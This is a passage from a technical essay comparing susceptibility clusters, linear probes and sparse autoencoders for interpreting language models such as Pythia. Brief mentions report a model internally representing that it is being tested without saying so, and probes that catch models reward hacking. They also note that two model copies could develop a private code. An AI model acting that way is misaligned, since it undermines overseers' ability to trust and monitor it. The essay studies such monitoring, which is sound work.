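The score also depends on how broad the label is. The published list describes one cluster as the content of closing HTML tags, but the label used in the check also includes citations. With this wider label, 28 of 30 tokens fit (93%). Four of those 28 were citation codes, so only 24 (80%) would have fit the narrower label.

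A cluster can also easily score highly when nearly all its tokens are the same. Of the twelve clusters, one consists mostly of the word "be", one of the word "will" and one of the symbol `>`. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster, a measure of their variety, is 1.23, about the same as for a cluster with two to four equally common tokens. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues clustered tokens by the gradients of their losses and also noted that most of their clusters involved predicting the same token.

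A harder test would be to give someone the labels and a set of new tokens, and ask them to predict each token's cluster. This would penalise labels that are too broad and show whether people can tell the four clusters of `<` apart.

### Text or model?

In the theory, propensities come from the text and responses from the model. If a group of tokens has similar weights in the strong modes, the tokens would have similar susceptibility vectors even if the model's responses to those modes were chosen at random, because each vector would be a similar mixture of the same responses. A cluster is therefore evidence that the model responds to a pattern in some way, but not that any part of the model specialises in it.

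Many of the clusters would be easy to find without a model. A simple text search can find "be" after "to", "States" after "United", or a comma after "ECT" in a list of email addresses. *Towards Spectroscopy* does not compare its clusters with those made by grouping tokens by the text alone, for example by each token and the two before it, so it is hard to tell how many of the 510 depend on anything the model has learned.

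A few clusters are more promising because the nearby text isn't enough to identify them. One consists of line breaks in court opinions with limited line length. To predict such a break, a model needs some information about how long the line already is. Michaud and colleagues found a similar cluster using gradients and a different clustering method. That is better evidence that the model has learned something specific, though not that one component is responsible for it.

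Some evidence also suggests that the clusters reflect more than the text alone. The same text and search produced only 288 clusters when random noise replaced the SGLD samples, so the result depends on how the weights move. The clusters also stay fairly well separated in larger Pythia models, and about half of them match SAE features, but this is weaker evidence because all these models learned from the same text.

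The clearest test would be to repeat the search on an untrained or barely trained Pythia-14M. If the theory is right, the model should have almost no response to most modes, and the clusters should appear as it learns. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, the average susceptibilities for patterns such as induction and closing brackets were small at first and then grew quickly. If an untrained model already had hundreds of the same clusters, they would mostly reflect the text and the network's design.

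The published list would also be more useful if it showed which of the 32 components respond most strongly for each cluster. It gives every cluster a description and, where available, a category and a matching SAE feature. Unlike with the smaller transformer, we learn much more from these results about which tokens belong together than about which parts of the network handle them.

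## How probes and sparse autoencoders read activations

About half of the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M match features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The significance of these matches depends on how good SAE features are, and researchers disagree about that. They have tested activation-based methods far more than susceptibilities, so we know much more about where activation-based methods fail.

### Training a probe

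A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the network's activations. Suppose we want one that recognises farewells:

1. Collect texts and label each one as a farewell or not.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activation vector $a$ at a chosen layer and position.
3. Fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the number $p$ below is close to 1 for farewells and close to 0 for other texts.
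4. Calculate $p$ for texts that played no part in the fitting, and count how often the probe is right.

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

With 512 activation dimensions there are only 513 numbers to fit, so probes are cheap to train and cheap to run.

How well a probe works depends on which layer and positions it reads. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, for their 2025 report *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Probes on layer 20 were the most reliable. Taking the maximum over all positions in the text generally worked best, but using only the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well.

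### A property can be decodable but unused

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses the property. Sometimes the model can't be using it.

For example, suppose we label each of 300 words heads or tails by tossing a coin. Before the first layer, the activation for each word is just the vector the model looks up for it. If these vectors have 512 dimensions, they are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any set of labels there is a $w$ that fits them perfectly. The probe will also be right every time on new sentences, as long as they use the same 300 words. But the model can't be using the labels, because we tossed the coins after training it.

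Testing the probe on new words would expose this, since its accuracy would drop to about 50%. But a model might also compute in one layer that a text is a farewell and not use that information in any later layer. This is harder to detect, because the probe would work on any farewell.

One can check by ablation. If $u$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, replace $a$ with

$$a - (a\cdot u)\,u$$

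which removes everything the activation had along that direction, and let the rest of the model run. If predictions on farewells stay the same, the model probably wasn't using that direction. (It could still have a second copy of the information elsewhere.)

A probe also needs labels, so we can only train one for a property we have already thought of. SAEs are meant to find properties without labels.

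### How an SAE decomposes an activation

SAEs are based on two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

A 512-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 is a right angle. If 20 other concepts are active with strength 1, together they disturb the reading along a given direction by about 0.2, which is tolerable. If 32,768 were active at once, the disturbance would be about 8, and no concept could be read. So superposition only works if few concepts are active at a time.

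An SAE uses this sparsity to recover the directions. For activations with 512 dimensions, it might have 32,768 features, 64 times as many. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define as follows. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\big)$$

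ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat x = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most feature activities to zero. Multiplying each activity by the length of $d_i$ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

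The L1 penalty makes every active feature come out too weak by $\lambda/2$. Suppose an activation is exactly 4 times one feature's direction, which has length 1, and $\lambda = 1$. Minimising $(4-f)^2 + f$ then gives $f = 3.5$ instead of 4. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different design to address problems with this penalty.

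Several later designs instead limit the number of active features. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest feature values. JumpReLU SAEs set a feature to zero below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged above. Their training adds a fixed penalty for each active feature. In the example, the feature would keep its value of 4.

### Labelling features and testing the labels

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't label the features it finds. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and usually ask a language model what those texts have in common. One way to check the label is to have a second language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fits the activating text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They tested features chosen for their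 straightforward interpretations, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so the scores aren't representative of a typical feature.

These labels describe when a feature is active but not what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore calls them correlational. For example, a feature could change which earlier positions an attention head attends to without corresponding to any recognisable word.

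Researchers can find out what a feature does by changing it. Steering adds some multiple of $d_i$ to the activation, and ablation subtracts $f_i d_i$. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Alibaba's Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. They chose features that were strongly active on the words of a sample refusal, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase like "I'm sorry". This shows that the features influence what the model writes, but a feature that only made the model more apologetic would also pass the test.

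Liu and Deng ablated features whose decoder direction, multiplied by the model's output weights, points at a coherent group of tokens. They compared each one with a feature of similar size that doesn't point at one. Ablating the coherent feature changed the score of its top token more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. About a quarter of features in the Gemma 2 models count as coherent, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection.

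### How far SAEs have been taken

Templeton and colleagues made the best-known attempt to train SAEs at scale in 2024, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

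About 65% of the largest SAE's features were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens, which left about 12 million live features. In the middle SAE, 35% were dead, and in the smallest, 2%. Templeton and colleagues said that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computations.

More recently, researchers have mostly worked on training SAEs across many layers of open models. He et al. trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They also trained SAEs on some layers of Qwen3-8B. Their SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B have about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. Google DeepMind has released similar collections for its Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope, and LlamaScope is a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B.

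Even good SAE reconstructions leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's activations at one layer, the model typically predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes an enormous amount of training, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is a serious decline even though it may look small.

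### Comparing SAEs with ordinary probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few SAE features should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues tested this with harmful requests. Some of their 4,046 training examples contained jailbreaks (text added to get a model to comply). Their 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and had different jailbreaks. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking for synonyms of key words in a dangerous prompt.

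The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse on the unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the useful information. This is the most damaging result, since it can't be due to using too few features.

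The one success was that SAE features quickly revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed them. Smith and colleagues point out that removing them made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the ordinary probes might otherwise have learned those differences.

Detecting harmful intent is only one task, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on many more datasets. SAE probes sometimes did better on an individual dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods also found accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as SAEs did, which weakens the case for the one success at DeepMind.

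AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that SAE steering did worse on it than two simple alternatives, asking for the behaviour in the prompt and difference-in-means. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

Smith and colleagues said in 2025 that their team was giving SAE research a lower priority because of the overall pattern of negative results, not only their own. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. That seems reasonable, because all these comparisons use tasks for which someone already had labels or knew which concept to steer towards. SAEs were originally attractive because they could find things nobody had thought to label, and it is much harder to score a method on that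 ability.

### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

SAEs may do poorly on these tasks because they don't find the right features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) made artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance.

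These two figures are compatible because any two different directions in a plane can reconstruct every vector in that plane, so a good reconstruction doesn't show which directions generated the data. Sparsity is meant to identify those directions, but it mostly didn't in this test.

Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on real models with versions that use random features. Chanin reports that the random versions matched the trained ones on automatic labelling, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE learned anything in training. The same comparison would be useful for testing the matches between SAE features and susceptibility clusters.

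Chanin examined SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests. He repeated each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores during SAE training, and compared scores with the SAEs' true quality on artificial data.

| Test | What it measures | Variation between repeat runs | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | how well a few features classify text, on 113 datasets | 0.2% | most reliable, but struggles to separate similar SAEs |
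| Automatic labelling | how well a label predicts a feature's activity | 0.5% | no check against true features, because artificial data has no text |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing features removes a probe's bias | 3–6% | a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing features harms only the intended probe | 3–39% | with many features removed, the score falls as training goes on |

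Chanin recommends dropping the last two tests. When he compared SAEs that differed in only one setting, only seven of the 34 scores he tracked differed clearly between versions, and four of those seven just measured reconstruction. On several others, the best-scoring version changed each time the training was repeated.

This affects claims of progress more than the negative results. A new design's small lead over an old one on SAEBench may be noise. But the harmful-request experiment didn't use SAEBench, and the gap there was large.

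Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features reappear when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start. By comparison, four separately trained 3-million-parameter transformers all had a susceptibility component that picked out the induction circuit. This result is more stable but much coarser, because it involves sorting sixteen heads instead of thousands of features.

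### Does the model need single-token features?

A feature that responds to only one token is the easiest kind to check, because its expected effect is clear. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues studied such features among 3.9 million from six models. They ablated these features and recorded the change in the token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability.

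The logit fell significantly more than it did for comparison features in 178 of 208 layers. This is partly expected, because Cho and colleagues chose features whose decoder directions were close to the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for it. The Gemma 2 models use the same vectors to compute their output, so subtracting such a direction from the residual stream tends to lower that token's logit directly. They checked for this by comparing with other features equally close to an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

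Most of the effects are small. For common nouns, which made up about half the features, the average fall was 0.063, which lowers the odds of the token by about 6% if nothing else changes. For numbers, the fall was 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 40%.

The results also varied with the family of SAEs. After a LlamaScope feature was ablated, the token stayed close to its earlier rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time, which suggests that other features make up for the loss. For Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62–71%. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how each team trained its SAEs. But the two families also cover different models, Llama and Gemma, so the cause could equally be the model. On Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope's figure was 91%, closer to LlamaScope's.

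A fairer comparison used two families of SAEs on the same Gemma models. For the same 627 tokens, ablating features from one family disrupted later layers more than ablating features from the other. So even in the simplest case, what ablating a feature reveals about a model depends partly on which SAE the feature came from.

### Reading neurons without an SAE

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this impression was mostly mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the original examples.

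He now thinks that most neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions began with one and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these functions were unrelated.

His best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model in which he and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He improved its architecture without changing its size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, those neurons should have combined unrelated concepts.

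Counting each neuron's positive and negative extremes separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run of the model, the loss rose by 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also ablated neurons and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the descriptions alone, which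 repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

The last of these results is the most convincing because it requires predicting how strongly a neuron activates on each token. Even a vague description makes it easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. Bushnaq's point about SAEs also applies here, since a 2.9% rise in loss could represent a good deal of training. The descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

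Even if Goodfire is right, neurons can't replace SAEs everywhere. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so it makes sense to treat it as a unit. The residual stream, where most of the SAEs above were trained, has no such units, because one can rotate it without changing what the model computes. Attention heads don't contain neurons either, and neither does the 3-million-parameter transformer in which susceptibilities recovered the induction circuit.

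### Translating activations into text

Other recent tools describe an activation in words instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained, at Anthropic, two copies of a language model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

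This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, or the first could add plausible details that the second ignores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. A probe could have found this too, but only if someone had thought to look for it and had labelled examples.

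The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, is simpler. It uses one linear map per layer to show which concepts the model is representing at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

These tools are part of a change in the goals of the large interpretability teams. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a complete account of a network's mechanisms to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write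 is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour.

Ordinary probes remain useful for this kind of monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presented probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score. Lindsey says that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

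## What the two approaches share and where they differ

Probes and SAEs can monitor a model while it runs because they use activations the model computes anyway, but susceptibilities require many runs with altered weights. The two kinds of method also give different information, which is easiest to see by applying both to the same token.

### One bracket, three methods

One of the maths problems in *Towards Spectroscopy* begins "Let p(b) = -b - 14". The context of the first "(" token ends with "Let p".

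In Pythia-14M, the bracket has 32 susceptibilities, one for each component, and they concern how well the model predicts "(" after "Let p". A strongly negative standardised value for one attention head would suggest that the head helps to predict brackets like this one, but we couldn't learn from it what the head computes.

A probe or an SAE instead reads the activation vector at the bracket in one layer. A probe for function notation turns this vector into a probability, and an SAE turns it into a list of active features. In Pythia-70M, for example, feature 834 of the layer 3 SAE is usually active on brackets after function names. The feature identifies a direction in the residual stream, but not which heads or MLPs wrote to it.

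| | Susceptibility | Probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the weights of one component, and in separate chains all the weights | nothing | nothing |
| What stays fixed | the text, and in the one-component chains all other weights | the text and all weights | the text and all weights |
| One data point | a token in its context, with its loss at every draw | an activation vector with a label | an activation vector |
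| Output for the bracket | the response of each of 32 components to slightly more weight on this token | the probability of one property | the activity of 32,768 features, mostly zero |
| What to train or sample | several SGLD chains for each component | about 500 numbers, using labelled examples | about 34 million numbers, using a large set of activations |
| Readable in one forward pass | no | yes | yes |

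The difference is larger than the last row suggests. The published settings for Pythia-14M use 400 draws for each of the 32 components and 400 more for the whole network. Each new token therefore requires a forward pass through 13,200 altered networks, assuming they have all been saved.

Susceptibilities need much less text than SAEs, but not obviously less computation. *Towards Spectroscopy* points out that its clusters come from only 780,000 tokens, whereas a well-known set of SAEs from 2023 used 8 billion data points. But computing the loss on each of the 780,000 tokens in 13,200 networks gives about 10 billion losses.

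Both methods treat a token's vector as a sum. SAEs add up feature directions multiplied by their activity, while the susceptibility approach adds up responses to modes multiplied by the token's propensities. SAE training estimates both the directions and the activity, but nobody can calculate the propensities for real text. The researchers suggest that analyzing larger models may require dictionary learning on the susceptibility vectors, which would combine the two approaches because SAEs are a form of dictionary learning.

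### A weight change is also an activation patch

Moving a head's weights and editing its output sound like different experiments, but Ji and colleagues show that the first is a special case of the second. Let $o_C(x;u)$ be the output of component $C$ on a text $x$ after its weights have moved by $u$. The output has then changed by

$$\Delta o_C(x;u) = o_C(x;u) - o_C(x;0)$$

Now put the trained weights back, run the model on the same text, and add $\Delta o_C$ to the component's output at every position. Researchers call this kind of edit a patch. The model's predictions are now exactly those of the network with the altered weights:

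$$p_{w^*+u}(y|x) = p_{w^*}^{\,\mathrm{patch}\,\Delta o_C(x;u)}(y|x)$$

This works because a component affects the rest of the network only through its output. If that output is the same, the later layers compute the same final probabilities. Ji and colleagues checked this on one MLP and one attention head in Pythia-1B. The patch reproduced every log probability exactly for the MLP and to within about 0.00002 for the head, a difference due to rounding.

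Every draw in a one-component SGLD chain corresponds to an activation patch that would give the same losses. Weight-space methods therefore share some of the problems of activation-based experiments. Baker and colleagues mention one of these, self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for an ablated component and so hide its role. Later layers would do the same for a weight change that altered the component's output by the same amount.

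Many activation patches don't correspond to any weight change. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. Raising the weight to 2.1 adds 0.1 to the output when the input is 1, and 0.5 when the input is 5. A patch can add 0.1 in both cases, which no value of the weight can do. Zero-ablating an attention head does correspond to a weight change, setting the head's output weights to zero, but that change is large. Ablating an SAE feature in the residual stream usually doesn't correspond to a weight change in any single component, because many components write to the same direction.

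The identity also lets researchers interpret a weight change with activation-based tools. Ji and colleagues took eight draws for an attention head in layer 14 that helps Pythia-1B choose the right closing bracket. There are four types of bracket, so three directions are enough to tell them apart. On synthetic strings of brackets, patching in only the part of $\Delta o_C$ along these three directions had 67% of the full patch's effect on the predictions, measured by KL divergence. Patching in the part along random sets of 94 directions had only 3–4% of the full effect.

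On brackets in ordinary text, the same three directions gave 5%, compared with about 3% for the random sets. So on ordinary text, most of the effect of moving this head's weights has little to do with the type of bracket. The losses alone would not have revealed this, because a rise in loss doesn't show which directions in the head's output caused it.

### What averaging over weight changes adds and loses

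An ablation makes a single change, replacing a component's output, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement. Ji and colleagues removed all eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B in two reasonable ways and measured how far the logit of the correct closing bracket fell relative to that of an incorrect one. On synthetic strings, it fell by 1.78 when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and by 0.14 when they used each head's average output at that position. Averaging over many small weight changes requires no replacement value and covers directions that nobody thought to test.

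Perturbing a network's weights requires deciding how far to move each one. Ji and colleagues estimated an LLC for each of the 144 components and compared the resulting ranking of components with the ranking from zero ablation. They first moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of weights in its matrix, then repeated the test with the same absolute spread for every weight.

| How far the weights move | Rank correlation on synthetic brackets | Rank correlation on brackets in ordinary text |
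|---|---|---|
| In proportion to typical weight size | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| By the same absolute amount | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The two versions also differ in the overall size of the moves, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. Either way, the researcher has replaced one arbitrary choice with another.

Averaging also loses information about direction. An ablation pushes a component's output in one particular direction, while the LLC estimate combines the effects of many directions, so the two can rank components differently even when every change is tiny. Ji and colleagues tested whether the correlation on ordinary text is low because an ablation is a large change and the weight changes are small. They shrank each component's output by anything from 1% to 100%, and the correlation only moved from 0.19 to 0.16, so size isn't the explanation.

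Like the LLCs in these tests, susceptibilities average over weight changes, and the average can hide a strong effect. For example, two draws might push a head's output in opposite directions. The first raises the loss on our bracket by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 0.2, while both raise the average loss by 0.01. The covariance between the two losses is zero because the average loss is the same in both draws. The linear term in the one-weight network cancelled in the same way. Yet the head does affect the bracket, and steering its output in either direction would show this.

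It may also help explain why Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the effect of ablating the head. Given the identity above, that result would otherwise be surprising, since both involve changing the same output. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an experiment could do so by recording the effect of each draw separately instead of only the covariance.

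The covariance shows whether changes that damage the model's prediction of this token also tend to damage its predictions overall, which a single patch can't show. But it doesn't measure how much the prediction of this token depends on the head.

### How the clusters were matched with SAE features

*Towards Spectroscopy* contains the one direct comparison between susceptibilities and SAEs. It reports a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters, or 50.8%. The SAEs come from Lan and colleagues (2025), who trained them on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. The researchers used layers 2, 3 and 4, with 32,768 features in each. For every cluster, they did the following:

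1. Take up to 30 of the cluster's tokens, each with about 30 tokens of text on either side.
2. Run Pythia-70M on each piece of text and record how active every feature is at every position.
3. Rank the features by their average activity on the cluster's own tokens, the targets.
4. Count a feature as unusually active on a target if its activity there is at least 0.1 and at least the 90th percentile for that piece of text.
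5. Go through the top-ranked features and accept the first one that is unusually active on at least 80% of the targets.

To check whether the feature is simply active everywhere, they then applied the same test to up to 30 tokens from each of 20 other clusters, chosen at random. Almost all of these baselines were below 5%.

Our bracket is an example of a match. In one cluster of brackets after function names (C95), feature 834 was unusually active on 93.3% of the targets, compared with a baseline of 4.3%. In a cluster of the words "True" and "False" as answers to maths problems (C250), the best feature was unusually active on 90% of the targets, compared with a baseline of 0.2%.

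These matches aren't luck, because even with 98,304 features to choose from across three layers, a feature active on a random 5% of tokens would have practically no chance of passing on 24 of 30 targets. The dictionary's size does matter, though, because it leaves room for many features that each detect a single token.

### What the 50.8% figure shows

The biggest weakness of the comparison is the position at which it reads the SAE's activations. The bracket's susceptibility concerns how the model predicts "(", which happens at the position of "p". The matching rule uses activations from the position of the bracket, where the model has already received the bracket as input and is predicting "b". A feature that is active on every "(" would therefore match a cluster of "(" tokens, even if it had nothing to do with predicting them. Reading the SAE one position earlier would fix this.

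The baseline doesn't rule out such features. Most of the 20 comparison clusters contain other tokens, so a feature that simply detects "(" would rarely be active on them. Even one cluster made up entirely of "(" tokens would raise the baseline by only about 5 percentage points, which is close to the 4.3% for feature 834. A better baseline would use the same token outside the cluster, such as the bracket in "(see below)".

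The published list of clusters suggests that this is a real problem. A single layer 2 feature matches three different clusters of the word "and" (C55, C59 and C112), and another matches the clusters for four-space and eight-space indentation. In both cases, the matching feature doesn't capture what distinguishes the clusters from each other.

In roughly the first third of the list, nearly all the grammar clusters with a match consist of one repeated token, for example "such", "also" or "which". The clusters that group different words with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should", mostly have no match. Matches for these clusters would have been the most informative, because they seemed to show most clearly that susceptibilities reflect a token's function. There are exceptions among the maths clusters, where "True" and "False" share a feature, as do "smaller", "greater" and "bigger".

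Other parts of the method probably make the match rate too low. Pythia-70M receives only about 30 tokens before the target, so the test misses any pattern that depends on earlier text. The test also uses only 30 targets, so a feature that is unusually active on 75% of a cluster's tokens would still pass about a third of the time, and one at 85% would fail about 15% of the time. This sampling error could explain why C95 has a match while C81, another cluster of brackets after function names, has none.

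*Towards Spectroscopy* warns against reading too much into the match rate, because its clustering assigns each token to one cluster, while many SAE features are usually active on the same token. If two patterns both help explain the bracket, the cluster may reflect one pattern while the most active feature reflects the other.

The clusters and the features also come from different models. The clusters come from Pythia-14M, but there were no SAEs for that model, so the researchers used features from Pythia-70M. They had also found 254 clusters in Pythia-70M. Matching those with the same SAEs would have compared the two methods on a single model, without any new training.

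The study also doesn't measure agreement in the other direction, from SAE features to clusters. The 259 matches involve at most 259 of the 98,304 features, or about 0.3%. Some of the rest may never be active, and others may be copies of the same feature in different layers. But nobody has counted the useful features that have no matching cluster, so we don't know how much of what SAEs find is missing from the susceptibilities.

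The most useful missing number is the match rate for groups of tokens chosen without using susceptibilities. These groups could be defined by the text alone, for instance all cases of "and" after a comma, and matched by the same rule. Another good comparison would be the 288 clusters that the search found when random noise replaced the SGLD samples. If these groups also matched about half the time, the 50.8% match rate would not be evidence of anything specific to susceptibilities. Without these comparisons, the result supports the modest claim that many clusters consist of tokens on which some SAE feature is also active, but it is only weak evidence for the abstract's claim that both methods recover similar structure.

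### No direct comparison with probes

No published work seems to compare susceptibilities with probes. The closest is an experiment by Ji and colleagues on Pythia-1B. They trained probes on layer 2 activations from 154 points in training to predict the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket. They compared the probes' accuracy with how much the loss rose when SGLD moved the weights of each component.

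| Measurement of each component | Median correlation with probe accuracy | After removing the trend over training | For changes between neighbouring checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under SGLD | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Zero ablation | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The last column suggests that the two curves share a general shape but don't rise and fall together, despite the weight-space measurement's strong results in the first two columns. Part of the shared shape comes from the growth of the weights during training. Controlling also for each component's typical weight size lowers the correlation to 0.46. The measurement also comes from SGLD chains that moved weights by several times their own size, and none of the measurements that stayed close to the trained weights followed the probe. The experiment involves no shift in the data, so it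 measures something simpler than a susceptibility.

In the same experiment, Ji and colleagues also trained a probe for nesting depth, the number of brackets currently open. On strings with two types of bracket, it explained 86% of the variance before the model was trained, whereas the probe for distance started at 3% and reached 68%. A probe can therefore succeed by using information that even a random network passes along, and we can't tell from its final score alone whether it has done so.

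Susceptibilities might do better here, because the theory of modes predicts almost no response to a pattern that the model hasn't learned. One could test this by training the same simple classifier twice at each checkpoint to predict nesting depth, once from activations and once from susceptibility vectors. If the classifier trained on activations were accurate from the start and the one trained on susceptibilities became accurate only later in training, that would be good evidence that susceptibilities can separate what a model has learned to use from what is merely present in its activations.

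## Whether susceptibilities measure more than curvature

Sampling with SGLD takes by far the most compute of any step in estimating susceptibilities, and it may not be necessary. Ji and colleagues point out that, near a trained network, any estimate that averages the loss over nearby weights is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections. The Fisher information describes how fast a model's predictions change as its weights move, so it measures curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in each direction. It is already a standard way to judge how important weights are, and one can compute it without SGLD. If the corrections are tiny, SGLD measures little besides curvature and takes longer than computing the Fisher information directly.

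The one-weight network shows how this could be true of susceptibilities. Its average loss, $50v^2$, has a second derivative of 100. The extra loss on A tokens, $100v^2$, has a second derivative of 200, and the posterior variance is 1/600. Multiplying the two second derivatives by the squared variance and halving the result gives 0.028, which is the size of the susceptibility calculated earlier. For many weights and quadratic losses, the same calculation gives

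$$\chi = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,\Sigma\,D\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \Sigma = (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

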